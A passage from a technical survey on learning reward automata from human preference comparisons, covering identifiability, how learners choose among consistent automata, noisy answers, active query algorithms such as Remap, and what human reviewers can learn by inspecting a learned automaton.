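In tests of the approach on four small simulated environments, data from the original policies left the odds exactly unchanged on each of ten random seeds. When the data included the missing behaviour, the average evidence for the true model ranged from a factor of about 10^87 to about 10^301. An earlier guarantee for learning such environments from fixed data assumes that the policy's data can distinguish the automaton's states. That assumption failed in three of the four environments, and held in the fourth only because the policy reached a single state at each step, which left no states to distinguish.

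Taking a neglected action more often doesn't always help distinguish the models. In one environment, the agent unlocks a payoff by pulling one lever and then a second, but the original policy never pulls the second lever. As the probability of pulling it rises from zero, the chance that three pulls separate the models grows to 1/8, then falls back to zero because an agent that always pulls the second lever never pulls the first. Choosing one action at a time by its expected information also failed here, since neither pull is informative alone. A search over whole action sequences found the right experiment in all four environments, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

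Random exploration did as well as designed experiments when the missing sequence was short. In corridors with the informative action at the far end, random exploration fell behind as the corridors grew. With eight rooms and five trajectories, the designed experiment multiplied the odds by about 1,000 (geometric mean), and random exploration by about 1.15.

### From observations to comparisons

The result about frozen odds also holds when answers take the place of observations. If two reward automata give every possible answer the same probability, for every pair of trajectories that the data can contain, no number of answers changes the odds between them. For example, suppose the agent in a building could go to the door first, but all the trajectories come from a well-trained agent that always fetches the key. These trajectories visit every state of the intended automaton: "start", "has key"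 and "opened". But they never include going to the door first, which is the one informative move. As in the T-maze, the data therefore never distinguish the intended automaton from the alternative, a two-state machine that rewards any attempt at the door. A less competent agent would supply the missing sequences here, but not in the building where the key blocks the way.

The search needs more adjustment. Murjani and Patel allow for rewards by treating them as part of each observation, so a difference in reward shows up at the step where it occurs. A comparison doesn't show the score of either sequence. Under final-state scoring, the side-by-side test for order-equivalence can take over, provided it also tracks the environment's state and follows only moves that the data-gathering agent might make. The data can't separate the automata if a strictly increasing map relates the recorded scores.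 (If any two of the agent's sequences may be compared, the converse also holds.)

With a key-first agent, the intended automaton and the two-state machine both score each sequence 0 or both score it 1, so a map exists from the first machine's scores to the second's. Once the agent may also try the door first, the sequence d scores 0 in the intended automaton and 1 in the two-state machine. The empty sequence scores 0 in both, so no map exists, because it would have to send 0 to both 0 and 1. This conflict identifies the missing comparison as d against the empty sequence, which tie under the intended automaton, while the two-state machine ranks d higher. The search now returns a pair of sequences to compare, whereas Murjani and Patel's version returns an action to try.

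Under summed scoring with Bradley-Terry noise and a known temperature, the probability of each answer depends on the difference between the two totals. Two reward machines therefore give the same answer probabilities exactly when one machine's total exceeds the other's by the same amount on every sequence in the data. A search can check this by recording the excess at each combination of states it reaches. If complete episodes are compared, the machines give different probabilities when two histories reach the same combination with different excesses and an episode can still be completed from there, or when two endings have different excesses. The altered key-and-door machine with a bonus for taking the key gives the same probabilities as the original, because its excess is 5 in "has key" but 0 wherever an episode can end. Noiseless answers under summed scoring are harder to check, because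 only the order of the totals matters and the totals can grow without limit.

All these searches start from two candidates already written down. The 54 automata that fitted the first four key-and-door answers form 1,431 pairs, which a user could test in moments. It remains an open problem in Murjani and Patel's setting whether a data set identifies a model within a whole class whose members nobody has listed.

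One advantage of comparisons over observed behaviour is that the person can judge a sequence that nobody has produced. Rahmani and Fu's bee-robot sequences were drawn at random from a set of events, without using a robot or a garden. In the building where the key blocks the way to the door, a researcher could still describe an agent that tries the locked door twice and ask whether that is better than doing nothing. If the person calls the two equally good, dd must score low, which leaves only the intended ranking of the three that were possible with at most three states. However, the person would be judging a situation they have never seen, and a written list of events may leave out details that would have changed their mind.

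## How learners choose one automaton among those that fit

After receiving the last answer, a learner has to return a single automaton, even if many still fit. Any rule for choosing among them amounts to an assumption about which are more likely to be right. The 54 three-state automata that fit the first four key-and-door answers are convenient for testing such rules because they include the intended automaton.

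### Fewest states

Most learners look for a smallest automaton that fits the data. Xu and colleagues describe the usual loop. The learner starts with n = 1 and gives a constraint solver a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some automaton with n states fits the data. If there is no solution, the learner adds 1 to n and tries again. Otherwise, the solution specifies the automaton.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives such a formula. The formula has a true-or-false variable for each transition ("event e leads from state p to state q") and one for each pairing of a prefix with a state ("this prefix ends in state q"). The constraints put the empty sequence in the start state, give each event exactly one destination from each state, and make the prefixes follow the transitions. Both teams learn from observed rewards, so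 a last constraint ties each output to the reward the agent received. With comparisons and final-state scoring, that constraint would instead order the ranks of the states where the two compared sequences end.

For the four key-and-door answers, the formula has no solution with one or two states. With three states it has 108 solutions, because each of the 54 automata appears once for each way of numbering its two non-start states. The loop stops at the first solution the solver finds, which depends on the order in which the solver tries values. A software update could therefore change the reward even if the answers stay the same. Half of the possible results give a high score for trying the locked door twice.

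Xu and colleagues defend choosing the smallest automaton that fits as a form of Occam's razor, and their convergence proof depends on it. The true automaton fits all the data, so a smallest automaton that fits never has more states than it does. Only finitely many transition structures are that small, so the learner eventually eliminates the wrong ones. Corazza and colleagues add that minimal automata are easier to interpret.

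A statistical argument also favours a low limit on states. Suppose a fixed random source supplies m independent, error-free comparisons, and the learner considers N automata. With probability at least 1 − δ, every automaton that fits all m comparisons gets at most a share ε of new comparisons from the same source wrong, provided that

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With two events and at most three states, there are 3⁶ = 729 transition tables and 13 ways to rank the states, allowing ties, so N is at most 9,477. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, 122 comparisons are enough. The figure rises to 185 for four states and 675 for ten. But the guarantee applies to every consistent automaton within the limit, so it gives no reason to prefer one of the 54 to another. It also holds only if the true automaton is within the limit, and we can't use the formula to check that.

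The argument against choosing the automaton with the fewest states is that using fewer states means treating some situations alike, and the person may never have been asked about the difference. Suppose a household robot should air the bedroom (a) and make the bed (b), in either order. The person says that ab is better than the empty sequence and that ba is as good as ab. An automaton that requires both jobs needs four states: neither done, only a done, only b done, and both done. Five automata with two states also fit, but all five give the high score for doing just one of the jobs. Choosing the fewest states therefore rules out the right automaton, as it did in the block-stacking task, where an automaton smaller than the true one fitted. States that record rare hazards are especially likely to be left out, because such a state is redundant until some comparison involves the hazard.

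*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) raises a different objection, that the smallest machine that predicts the rewards may leave out something the agent needs to remember. In its example, an agent must fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. The agent sees only which area it is in. The smallest machine has two states, which record whether the toilet has been visited but not whether the agent has the key. It describes the reward correctly, but an agent that relies on it for memory can't tell whether the door will open. Wu and colleagues therefore learn two small machines, one that predicts rewards and one that predicts what the agent will observe next. They use state merging on recorded rewards, which ran up to a thousand times faster than earlier methods.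 The two-state machine is still the right one for a reviewer who wants to know what is being rewarded, because the objection concerns the agent's memory and doesn't show that small machines misstate objectives.

The number of states is also only one measure of simplicity. Another is the number of transitions that change the state. The intended automaton has two of these and each of the other 53 has at least three, so minimising this number gives the intended one. A third measure is the number of conditions written on the arrows of the diagram. The intended automaton needs two, "k" on the first arrow and "d" on the second. An automaton that moves to the next state after any event, and gives the high score after any two events, needs none. It is therefore simpler by this measure and fits all four answers, but it rewards picking up the key twice. Parac and colleagues use a measure closer to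 counting conditions. Their learner minimises the length of the logical rules that describe the machine, plus a penalty for each example the machine gets wrong.

### Merging in a fixed order

Rahmani and Fu's learner merges each state of the prefix tree with the earliest state that the answers allow, rather than searching for the fewest states. It takes shorter sequences first and sequences of equal length in alphabetical order. In the key-and-door example, this order is why d merges with "start" instead of with k, so that d leads from "start" back to "start".

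Trying the earliest state first assumes that an event makes no progress unless the answers show otherwise. That suits the key-and-door task, but the order in which the learner tries merges can also decide the result for reasons unrelated to the person's preferences. The two answers about the bedroom are symmetric in a (airing the room) and b (making the bed). The learner reaches a first and merges it with the empty sequence, which forces b and ab into the same state, and that state takes the high rank of ab. The resulting automaton gives a high score for making the bed, whether or not the room has been aired. Swapping the two labels would make the learner reward airing the room and ignore the bed.

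Merging leaves three of the six key-and-door transitions undefined, and the user needs a convention to fill them:

| Where undefined transitions lead | Result for the four key-and-door answers |
|---|---|
| back to the same state | the intended automaton |
| to "start" | picking up the key a second time loses it, and any event after the door opens brings the score back to low |
| to a new low-scoring state that the automaton never leaves | a second k makes a high score impossible, and so does any event after the door opens |

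Parac and colleagues follow the first convention, as do Corazza and colleagues in their example machines. This convention works well when most events are irrelevant most of the time. Suppose the agent can also break a window, but no compared sequence includes that event. Under the first convention, breaking the window never changes the score, while under the third it makes a high score impossible from then on. The preference answers support neither result, and the choice of convention could matter more than any of the merges.

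### Structural assumptions

A learner can also restrict the candidate automata before fitting the data. Parac and colleagues, following earlier work, delete steps at which nothing happened and then reduce each run of identical events to a single event. This assumes that immediately repeating an event has no effect.

This assumption settles three of the four open transitions in the 54 candidates. The second k in kk changes nothing, so k keeps the automaton in "after k". Likewise, d keeps it in "after kd". If d led from "start" to "after k", a second d would move the automaton to "after kd", which the assumption rules out, so d must keep the automaton in "start". Only the transition on k from "after kd" stays open. It can lead to "after k" or "after kd", so two automata remain.

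| Assumption | Automata left, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Repeating an event immediately has no effect | 2 |
| The automaton never leaves the high-scoring state | 6 |
| A high score requires a k and, at some later point, a d | 18 |
| The first two together | 1 |

The second assumption is a common template for tasks that end in success. Xu and colleagues describe a class of machines with this form, and Parac and colleagues give their accepting states no outgoing transitions. The third assumption represents an engineer who knows the sub-tasks and their order but not what happens after the last one.

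Adding the first two assumptions to the four answers works as well as adding five more answers, without any more comparisons. But a wrong assumption can permanently exclude the true automaton. In Xu and colleagues' driving task, for example, a learner that collapses repeated events can't distinguish a legal stop of one time unit from an illegal stop of two, however much data it gets.

### Priors over automata

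Bayesian methods explicitly rank the candidates by giving each automaton a prior probability. The learner multiplies this prior by the probability of the observed answers given that automaton. If the answers are noiseless, that probability is 1 for automata that fit and 0 for the rest, so the automata that fit keep the same relative probabilities they had under the prior.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer reward machines from an expert's behaviour. Their data are the expert's actions and the events that preceded them, with no rewards or comparisons. They assume that the probability of the expert taking an action rises exponentially with the action's long-run reward. In early experiments they gave every machine the same prior probability, but they then switched to a prior in which each transition has a 3/5 chance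 of leading back to its own state and a 3/4 chance of giving no reward, with the remaining probability in each case spread evenly over the alternatives.

The self-loop part of this prior carries over to the 54 candidates. With three states, each transition has a 3/5 chance of being a self-loop and a 1/5 chance of leading to each of the other two states. The answers rule out one destination for d from "start", which leaves odds of three to one in favour of the self-loop. All four open transitions are self-loops in the intended automaton, so its probability is

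3/4 × 3/5 × 3/5 × 3/5 = 0.162.

That probability is three times any other candidate's and almost nine times the 1/54 under a uniform prior. The table shows the probability, under each prior, that a sequence has its intended score.

| Sequence | Intended score | Uniform prior | Self-loop prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| dd | low | 50% | 75% |
| kk | low | 67% | 80% |
| dk | low | 83% | 95% |
| dkd | high | 72% | 93% |
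| kdk | high | 33% | 60% |
| kdd | high | 33% | 60% |

Unlike the unweighted vote, a vote weighted by the self-loop prior gets all six sequences right. The prior does well because the key-and-door task has many self-loops. Another person might think of k as a switch, so that a second k puts the key back. They would give the same four answers, but the prior assigns their automaton a probability of only 5.4%.

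A uniform prior isn't neutral either. Raising the limit from three states to four adds 6,297 candidates, and a uniform prior gives the four-state automata a combined probability of 99%. For the two groups to be equally probable, each three-state automaton would have to be about 117 times as probable as each four-state one. Topper and colleagues avoid the issue by giving the learner the true number of states, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

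Topper and colleagues tested the method on three grid worlds, kept the best of three runs on each, and trained an agent on the inferred machine. The agent earned as much reward as the expert in a recharging task (1.0 on average) and more in two coffee-delivery tasks (0.68 against 0.55, and 2.0 against 1.37). It could beat the expert because the expert was deliberately noisy. These results show that the machines were good enough for the grids in which the expert acted, but not that their transitions were right. They also don't show how much the prior helped, since the paper reports no results for a uniform prior. The search raises the probability of the data, but not the prior, to a small power (between 1/300 and 1/50 by the end), because the data would otherwise have overwhelmed the prior.

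*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward* (2022) describes an earlier Bayesian method that starts from more knowledge. The designer supplies the machine's structure and leaves some rewards as symbols, and the learner infers their values from demonstrations. More recently, Shehab and colleagues inferred machines from an agent's policy without a prior, so they could list several solutions where a Bayesian search would have returned one. Remap, the query algorithm of Hsiung and colleagues, makes further queries instead.

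### Noise and tolerance

So far the data have been free of errors. When they contain errors, a learner that must fit every answer either returns too large an automaton or finds none. Suppose a person gives the nine key-and-door answers that single out the intended automaton, then says by mistake that kdkd is only as good as k. No three-state automaton fits all ten answers, so the loop moves on to four states. The automaton it finds has a second high-scoring state, which the agent enters by picking up the key after opening the door. Trying the door again from that state brings the score back to low. A reviewer would see an odd rule that comes only from the person's mistake. If the person had instead said that kdd is as good as k, contradicting an earlier answer, no automaton of any size would fit.

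Tolerating errors avoids this but allows more automata to fit. If the learner has the nine correct answers and a limit of three states but allows one wrong answer, eight automata fit instead of one. One of the seven additional automata gives the high score for trying the locked door twice, and another gives it for picking up the key twice. A learner that is given the error rate can rank the eight. At a rate of 1%, these nine answers are at least 99 times as likely under the intended automaton as under any of the others. A learner that accepts any automaton within its tolerance, without ranking them, must use one of the rules above to choose.

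Corazza and colleagues study the same trade-off with noisy rewards. In a stochastic reward machine, each transition produces a random reward from a limited range instead of a fixed number. The learner is given a bound on the noise and looks for a smallest machine whose average reward on each transition is within that bound of every reward observed there. Many machines usually qualify. In one example, the reward for one event is between 0 and 1, but the reward for another varies so much that the bound is 45. Any average from −44 to 45 then fits the first event. To choose among these machines, the learner sets each transition's average to the midpoint of the lowest and highest rewards observed there.

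Each method ran ten times on two tasks. In Mining, an agent finds equipment, digs up gold or platinum, and sells it at a fluctuating price. In Harvest, it plants, waters, harvests and sells a crop. Xu and colleagues' exact-fitting method timed out on both tasks because it kept trying larger machines to fit the noise. A second method averaged repeated runs of the same trajectory before fitting exactly. It learned more slowly in Mining, where it needed 20 repeats per trajectory. It got stuck in Harvest, where it needed only five but the same trajectory rarely came up again. The tolerant method learned the best policy in both tasks. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

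Noisy comparisons give a learner less information than noisy rewards. A noisy reward is usually close to the true one, so a midpoint or an average is informative. A wrong comparison reverses a preference or breaks a tie, so averaging helps only when questions are repeated or overlap.

The event labels can also be wrong, even if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose a sensor misses the agent picking up the key, so a successful run is recorded as d instead of kd. If the person prefers that run to one in which the agent only tried the locked door, d must be better than itself, so no automaton fits. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, give a similar example with rewards, in which a coffee delivery robot's sensors misplace the office and the obstacles. No reward machine can reproduce the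 true rewards from those labels. Their learner keeps a probability for each label at each location, updates it as measurements arrive, and learns a new machine when its best guess of the labels changes.

Even an accurate sensor can give many false reports of a rare event. Parac and colleagues consider a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Only 2 of the 108 squares have a coffee machine, so when the sensor reports coffee, it is right just 65% of the time. Their method, Prob-IRM, draws several plausible event sequences from each uncertain record. It then looks for a machine that balances short rules against penalties for the sequences it doesn't fit, with larger penalties for more frequent sequences. The agents it trained performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines. In 2026 Zhu et al. combined similar sampling with a genetic search, which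 repeatedly modifies candidate machines and keeps the better ones. They also report matching hand-engineered machines under severe noise. Both methods address errors in event labels, but neither learns from comparisons.

A learner that balances length against penalties can again miss rare hazards. If recording a hazard lengthens the rules by more than the penalty for ignoring it, the best-scoring machine leaves it out. Parac and colleagues warn that a learner can mistake rare but valid behaviour for noise in this way, and that the risk grows once the agent mostly repeats near-optimal routes. They therefore add artificial examples generated from the current machine to preserve what has already been learned, but these can't protect a hazard that the machine never included.

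## Asking comparisons that separate the remaining candidates

If the learner can still query the person, it can find two trajectories that the remaining automata rank differently and ask which is better, instead of picking an automaton by a rule. Any answer will contradict at least one candidate, which the learner can then discard.

### Turning a disagreement into a question

The side-by-side run that tests whether two automata are order-equivalent also finds a comparison that separates them when they are not. For example, the intended key-and-door automaton can be run alongside one of the 27 candidates in which d leads from "start" to "after k". Both give the empty sequence a low score, but after dd the intended automaton is in a low-scoring state and the other is in a high-scoring one. The learner can therefore ask about dd and the empty sequence, which tie under the intended automaton,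 while dd is better under the other. Comparing dd with kd works just as well, because kd scores high in all 54 candidates. The two sequences tie in half of the candidates and kd is better in the other half, so either answer leaves 27.

A comparison has three possible answers (better, worse or tied), so three comparisons can produce at most 27 different sets of answers. Identifying one automaton out of 54 therefore takes at least four comparisons in the worst case. With a limit of four states, there are 6,351 candidates, and by the same reasoning identifying one takes at least eight comparisons in the worst case.

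Comparing a new sequence with one whose score is already known, such as kd, wastes one of the three answers. Five questions of that kind can tell apart at most 32 automata, so the worst case needs at least six. (The five that singled out the intended automaton earlier were enough only because the answers were favourable.) A better opening question is whether kdk is better than kdkd. Of the 54 candidates, 24 predict a tie, 18 prefer kdkd and 12 prefer kdk. If each later question depends on the answers so far, a plan that starts this way identifies any of the 54 in at most five comparisons. For a person who has the intended automaton in mind, it runs as follows:

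| Question | Answer | Automata left |
|---|---|---|
| kdk or kdkd? | tie | 24 |
| dd or kd? | kd | 12 |
| kddd or kddkd? | tie | 4 |
| kk or kkd? | kkd | 2 |
| kdd or kd? | tie | 1 |

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) applies the same idea to formulas of temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "every pickup is eventually followed by a delivery". A teacher labels single sequences as acceptable or not. The learner keeps every formula within a size limit that is consistent with the labels so far, picks two of these formulas, and searches for a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects. If no such sequence exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops one without asking the teacher.

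With a simulated teacher, this learner identified all 36 target formulas, some of them from among millions of candidates. It started from ten labelled sequences and needed 6.2 more labels on average when it could ask about any sequence, or 2.5 when it was limited to sequences that a given environment allows. In the second case, it couldn't distinguish the target from formulas that differ only in ways the environment never reveals. These results depend on a good size limit, which Roy and Huang set at one above the target's size. A real user wouldn't know the target's size.

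### How Remap works

Listing every candidate soon becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Remap, which Hsiung and colleagues presented at the CAV conference in 2025, builds up a single automaton instead. It adapts L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning automata from labelled sequences. Remap uses final-state scoring, and it knows the possible events and scores in advance. It works in six steps:

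1. Set up a table with a row for each of several histories and a column for each of several continuations. Each cell stands for the unknown score of the history followed by the continuation.
2. Ask the teacher for enough comparisons to sort all the sequences in the table, and give tied sequences the same unknown.
3. Look for two histories whose rows match but stop matching after one more event. If there are any, add a column with the continuation that separates them. Also look for a one-event extension of a history whose row matches no existing state, and make it a new state. Repeat from step 2 until neither problem remains.
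4. Read an automaton off the table. Each distinct row is a state, and its output is still an unknown.
5. Have a constraint solver replace the unknowns with numbers from the known set of scores, in an order that agrees with the comparisons.
6. Show the automaton to the teacher. If it gives any sequence the wrong score, the teacher returns one such sequence and its correct score. Add that sequence and all its beginnings to the table as histories, and go back to step 2.

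On the key-and-door task, with 0 and 1 as the possible scores, the table starts with the empty sequence, k and d. All three tie, so the first automaton has one state and one unknown output. Suppose the solver sets that output to 0. The teacher returns kd as a counterexample because it should score 1, and Remap adds k and kd as histories. The empty sequence and k still tie, but d and kd don't, so appending d separates "start" from "has key", and Remap adds d as a column. The table's three distinct rows now give the intended states and transitions. The high unknown is 1 and the low one must be smaller, so the solver sets the low one to 0, and the new automaton passes the teacher's second check.

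By then the table contains 11 different sequences, and sorting them takes at least ten comparisons. That is twice as many as the plan for the 54 candidates uses, but the plan started with four answers and assumed that three states were enough. Remap does not assume a limit on the number of states because it relies on the teacher's checks.

### The bounds and the tests

The earlier bound of n + r − 1 checks, for a minimal true automaton with n states and r possible scores, holds because every failed check either reveals the correct value of an unknown or forces at least one more state. If m is the length of the longest counterexample the teacher returns, the number of comparisons grows as

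O(mn² ln(mn²)).

The mn² comes from the size of the table, which contains at most (n + m(n + r − 1))(1 + |Σ|)n different sequences, where |Σ| is the number of events. The logarithm comes from sorting these sequences. For the key-and-door run above, where m is 2, this limit is 99 sequences, nine times as many as Remap used.

The O notation treats r and |Σ| as fixed, but |Σ| can be large for reward machines. If a label is the set of facts that hold at one step, ten facts give 1,024 possible events, and the table needs a row for each event after each history.

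Hsiung and colleagues tested Remap on 14 tasks, four in a grid-world office and ten in a simplified version of Minecraft. A program that knew the true automaton acted as the teacher. When the teacher compared Remap's proposed automaton with the true one exactly, Remap always recovered the right one, as the theory guarantees. The number of comparisons was close to 0.21 N ln N, where N is the number of different sequences in the table. For 1,000 sequences, that is about 1,450 comparisons, whereas L* would need 1,000 labels.

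In a second version, the teacher checked each proposed automaton on random sequences, five events long on average, and accepted it if every score was right. Hsiung and colleagues ran this version 100 times per task, with 25 to 500 sequences per check for six of the Minecraft-like tasks. As the number of sequences per check increased, the share of runs that recovered the true automaton rose towards 100% on every task. Agents trained on the learned automata also came to earn as much reward as agents trained on the true ones.

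A sampled check can easily miss a rare difference. Suppose the person's ranking follows the altered key-and-door automaton described earlier, which gives a high score for exactly ten failed attempts at the door. With two events and the same sampling method, that sequence comes up about once in 38,000 draws. A check of 500 sequences would miss it about 99 times in 100.

### What the teacher has to know

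For Remap's guarantee to hold, the teacher must not only compare sequences but also notice whenever a proposed automaton is wrong, find a sequence that shows the error, and give that sequence's correct score. Someone who could do all this reliably might be able to write the automaton without help.

Sampling removes the need to find a counterexample, but it requires many judgments. To be 95% sure that an automaton gives the wrong score to at most 1% of random sequences, the teacher needs at least 369 sequences for the first check and 577 for the fourth. The key-and-door task can take up to four checks, which together require 1,893 sequences. At ten seconds each, judging them would take a person more than five hours, and each judgment is a score rather than a comparison.

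If only the ranking matters, a teacher doesn't need to give the correct scores and could instead point to two sequences that the automaton ranks wrongly. Hsiung and colleagues prove that any differently structured automaton that fits the comparisons must have more states than the proposed one. Each correction would therefore add a state, and n checks would be enough, although someone would still have to notice each wrongly ranked pair.

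Roy and Huang leave out such checks because they don't expect non-experts to judge whether a formula captures exactly what they want. Their learner relies on its size limit instead. An automaton learner also needs either a limit on states or a teacher who can detect errors, because otherwise it has no rule for when to stop asking.

*PALS* (Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues) automates part of the search for errors. Its variant of L* learns policies for games, and a tree search looks for behaviour that the source of preferences ranks above the current policy. This helps when a program can evaluate the preferences. Otherwise, a person would have to judge each candidate from the search.

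### Mixing comparisons with pass/fail labels

Shah and colleagues let the learner ask either whether a sequence passes or which of two sequences is better. Their target is an automaton that only accepts or rejects. An automaton that accepts everything fits any set of comparisons, so the learner needs some accept-or-reject labels. But people tend to get comparisons right more often than labels, so replacing some labels with comparisons could still help.

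The learner first finds two automata that fit the answers so far and collects up to four sequences that distinguish them. From these it prepares one label question and one comparison, each chosen to leave the fewest candidates in the worst case. It then weighs the effort each question takes against the share of candidates likely to remain. One estimate of that share assumes the least helpful answer other than "incomparable", and another averages the results of similar past questions. A bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which option works best, selects the estimate to use.

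In the main experiment, a robot had to learn that after crossing water it must visit a dryer before recharging. Shah and colleagues set the cost of a comparison at 1 and varied the cost of a label. Each time the label cost doubled, the learner requested 2.03 more comparisons for every label it saved.

That exchange rate doesn't hold everywhere. Shah and colleagues also tested the method on the Tomita languages, a common benchmark of seven small automata. The table shows their averages when a label cost eight times as much as a comparison. The last column gives the number of comparisons per label saved.

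| Tomita language | Labels, without comparisons | Labels, with comparisons | Comparisons | Comparisons per label saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 12.1 |

For languages 4 and 7, the learner needed more than eight comparisons for each label saved, so using both comparisons and labels was less efficient than using labels alone. This may be partly because the learner chooses one question at a time without planning ahead.

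A program acted as the teacher here too, and it also checked proposed automata and supplied counterexamples. For a 40-state automaton that counts events, the learner needed an average of 22.6 checks, regardless of how the other questions were weighted.

### Testing a policy instead of asking a person

Shehab and colleagues (2026) choose questions in a similar way, but they answer them using an agent's known policy. Each question is whether the agent acts differently after one trajectory than after another that ends in the same place. If it does, the two trajectories must lead to different states of the reward machine.

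The learner starts with short trajectories and finds many machines that fit the preferences. It samples some of these machines, generates pairs of longer trajectories, and counts how many of the sampled machines put both trajectories in a pair in the same state. The learner tests the 250 pairs that divide the sample most evenly, adds any new constraints, and moves on to trajectories one step longer.

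In the task of patrolling four rooms, trajectories of up to six steps left 1,152 candidates. With the larger of two sample sizes, the method narrowed these to the true machine, apart from renamed copies, by length 13 in 29 of 30 trials. Choosing pairs at random left 378 candidates on average. In a warehouse task that began with more than 150,000 candidates, the method found the true machine by length 12 in all 15 trials, again with the larger sample size. Random pairs had produced no useful constraint by length 20. With the smaller sample size, 25 of the 30 patrol trials succeeded by length 13, and the method needed trajectories of length 18 in the warehouse task.

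The learner can rule out candidates only when the agent acts differently after the two trajectories. If the agent acts the same way, the trajectories may still lead to different states, so the learner rules nothing out. With comparisons, a tie is as informative as a preference. The method also uses far more questions than a person could answer, up to 1,750 when going from length 6 to length 13 at 250 pairs per step. A program can look up the answers in a policy, and testing selected pairs took about half as long as using every trajectory up to length 9.

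### Whether people could answer these questions

Rahmani and Fu leave for future work the question of which pairs to show a person. The experiments with Remap and with Shah and colleagues' method used programs as teachers. A brief literature search in December 2026 found no experiment in which people answered comparisons posed by an automaton learner. The closest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of reward model.

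The number of comparisons is a problem mainly for larger automata. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asked each participant for ten comparisons per task and chose each one based on the earlier answers. *CRED* (2026) asked 25 participants for six per task. Five comparisons for the 54 key-and-door candidates would fit within either study's number. Remap's ten or more would be at the limit even before any checks, and the 1,460 for a table of 1,000 sequences would be far too many for one person in one sitting.

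Errors are harder to deal with because a good set of distinguishing questions has almost no redundancy, so a wrong answer usually goes unnoticed. If a person answers each comparison correctly 95% of the time, all five answers are right only 77% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises this to at least 96%, if the errors are independent. But someone who has misunderstood the task will probably make the same mistake all three times.

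Shah and colleagues' learner can detect and drop contradictory answers, but it needs more questions as the error rate rises. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent teachers to future work.

Ties may be the most serious obstacle. An automaton's states and transitions depend on them, and three of the five answers in the key-and-door plan were ties, but studies with people often avoid or discard them. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers chose between two robot movements and were told to avoid answering "equal". *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) left out all "can't tell" answers. If a form offers only two choices, a person who finds dd and kd equally good has to pick one, and the learner can't distinguish that pick from a preference. It would have to repeat the question and see whether the answer changed. Even then, someone who chose at random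 would pick kd five times in a row about 3% of the time.

People's preferences may also depend on things the events don't record. The *Residual Reward Models* interface showed volunteers the true total reward of each movement for reference, but in some close comparisons most of them still preferred the movement with the lower total, because a movement can score well and look clumsy. Similarly, in the key-and-door task, a person might prefer the smoother of two trajectories that both produce kd, although every candidate scores them equally.

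The sequences themselves can also be hard to judge. In the plan's third question, someone has to compare an agent that takes the key and tries the door three times with one that takes the key, tries the door twice, picks up the key again and tries the door once more. Few people have an opinion about which is better, and in many buildings the second sequence couldn't happen. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) notes that people commonly object to artificially generated comparisons because they are hard to interpret.

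A learner can use only attainable sequences, as Roy and Huang's does when it has a model of the environment, but some candidates may then remain indistinguishable. It could also use short, ordinary sequences, but it would then need more questions. How it generates the questions also seems to matter, since participants in the *CRED* study found CRED's comparisons easier to judge than those of the alternative methods.

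Roy and Huang's learner can also ask in plain language whether something required is missing or events happen in the wrong order, and then ask for details. Correct answers from the simulated teacher reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. A wrong answer can make the learner settle on the wrong formula if it uses the answer to narrow the search. If it uses answers only to decide which formulas to compare first, a mistake may waste a few questions but can't exclude the true formula.

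## What a reviewer learns from inspecting one candidate

After the last question, the learner returns an automaton that a person can read before an agent trains on it. Shah and colleagues list among the benefits of formal specifications that people can easily understand them and transfer them between environments. Bewley and colleagues make a similar case for reward trees, which use a series of yes/no rules to assign a reward to each step of a trajectory. The trees they learned from comparisons in a simulated aircraft task had about 20 leaves, few enough for a person to understand the whole tree. They argue that when a neural network assigns the rewards instead, it is nearly impossible to tell where an agent's behaviour comes from or whether it matches what people want.

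A reviewer who inspects the automaton can find a mistaken objective before it shapes any behaviour. This assumes that she reads the automaton correctly, that the agent will train on that automaton, and that the person's answers support what it shows.

### What the agent will earn and what the person wanted

The reviewer needs only the first two premises to work out what will earn the agent a reward. The other automata that fit the answers don't matter here, because the agent never trains on them. If the diagram has d leading from "start" to "after k", trying the locked door twice will earn the high score, so she can reject the automaton immediately.

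Whether the person wanted that reward is a separate question. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes this distinction for robots that follow plain-language instructions, which software translates into temporal logic. The robot's plan is correct relative to the translated specification. Inspecting the translation addresses whether it expresses the task the user intended, and the user has the original instruction to compare it with. Someone reviewing a learned automaton has only a list of answers that the learner has already made it fit, so she can add only her own idea of what a sensible person would want.

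The reviewer is in a better position if she gave the preferences herself. Approving the whole automaton is then equivalent to the check that Remap requires of its teacher, and a correct approval rules out every other ranking. But to approve it correctly, she has to notice any sequence that the automaton scores wrongly, which is as hard for her as it is for the teacher.

The second premise can fail without the reviewer knowing. Suppose a company trains a neural reward model on the person's comparisons, then fits a small automaton to the network's rankings for reviewers to read. The automaton matches the network on the sequences that the company used to fit it, but many other automata may also match the network on those sequences, and the reviewer sees only one of them. The agent still trains on the network, which may reward trying the locked door twice regardless of what the diagram shows.

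### Two forced arrows out of six

Suppose the learner has only the first four key-and-door answers and returns the intended automaton, one of the 54 that fit them. The reviewer sees six arrows but can't tell by looking at them that the answers force only two. The learner's own rules determined the other four.

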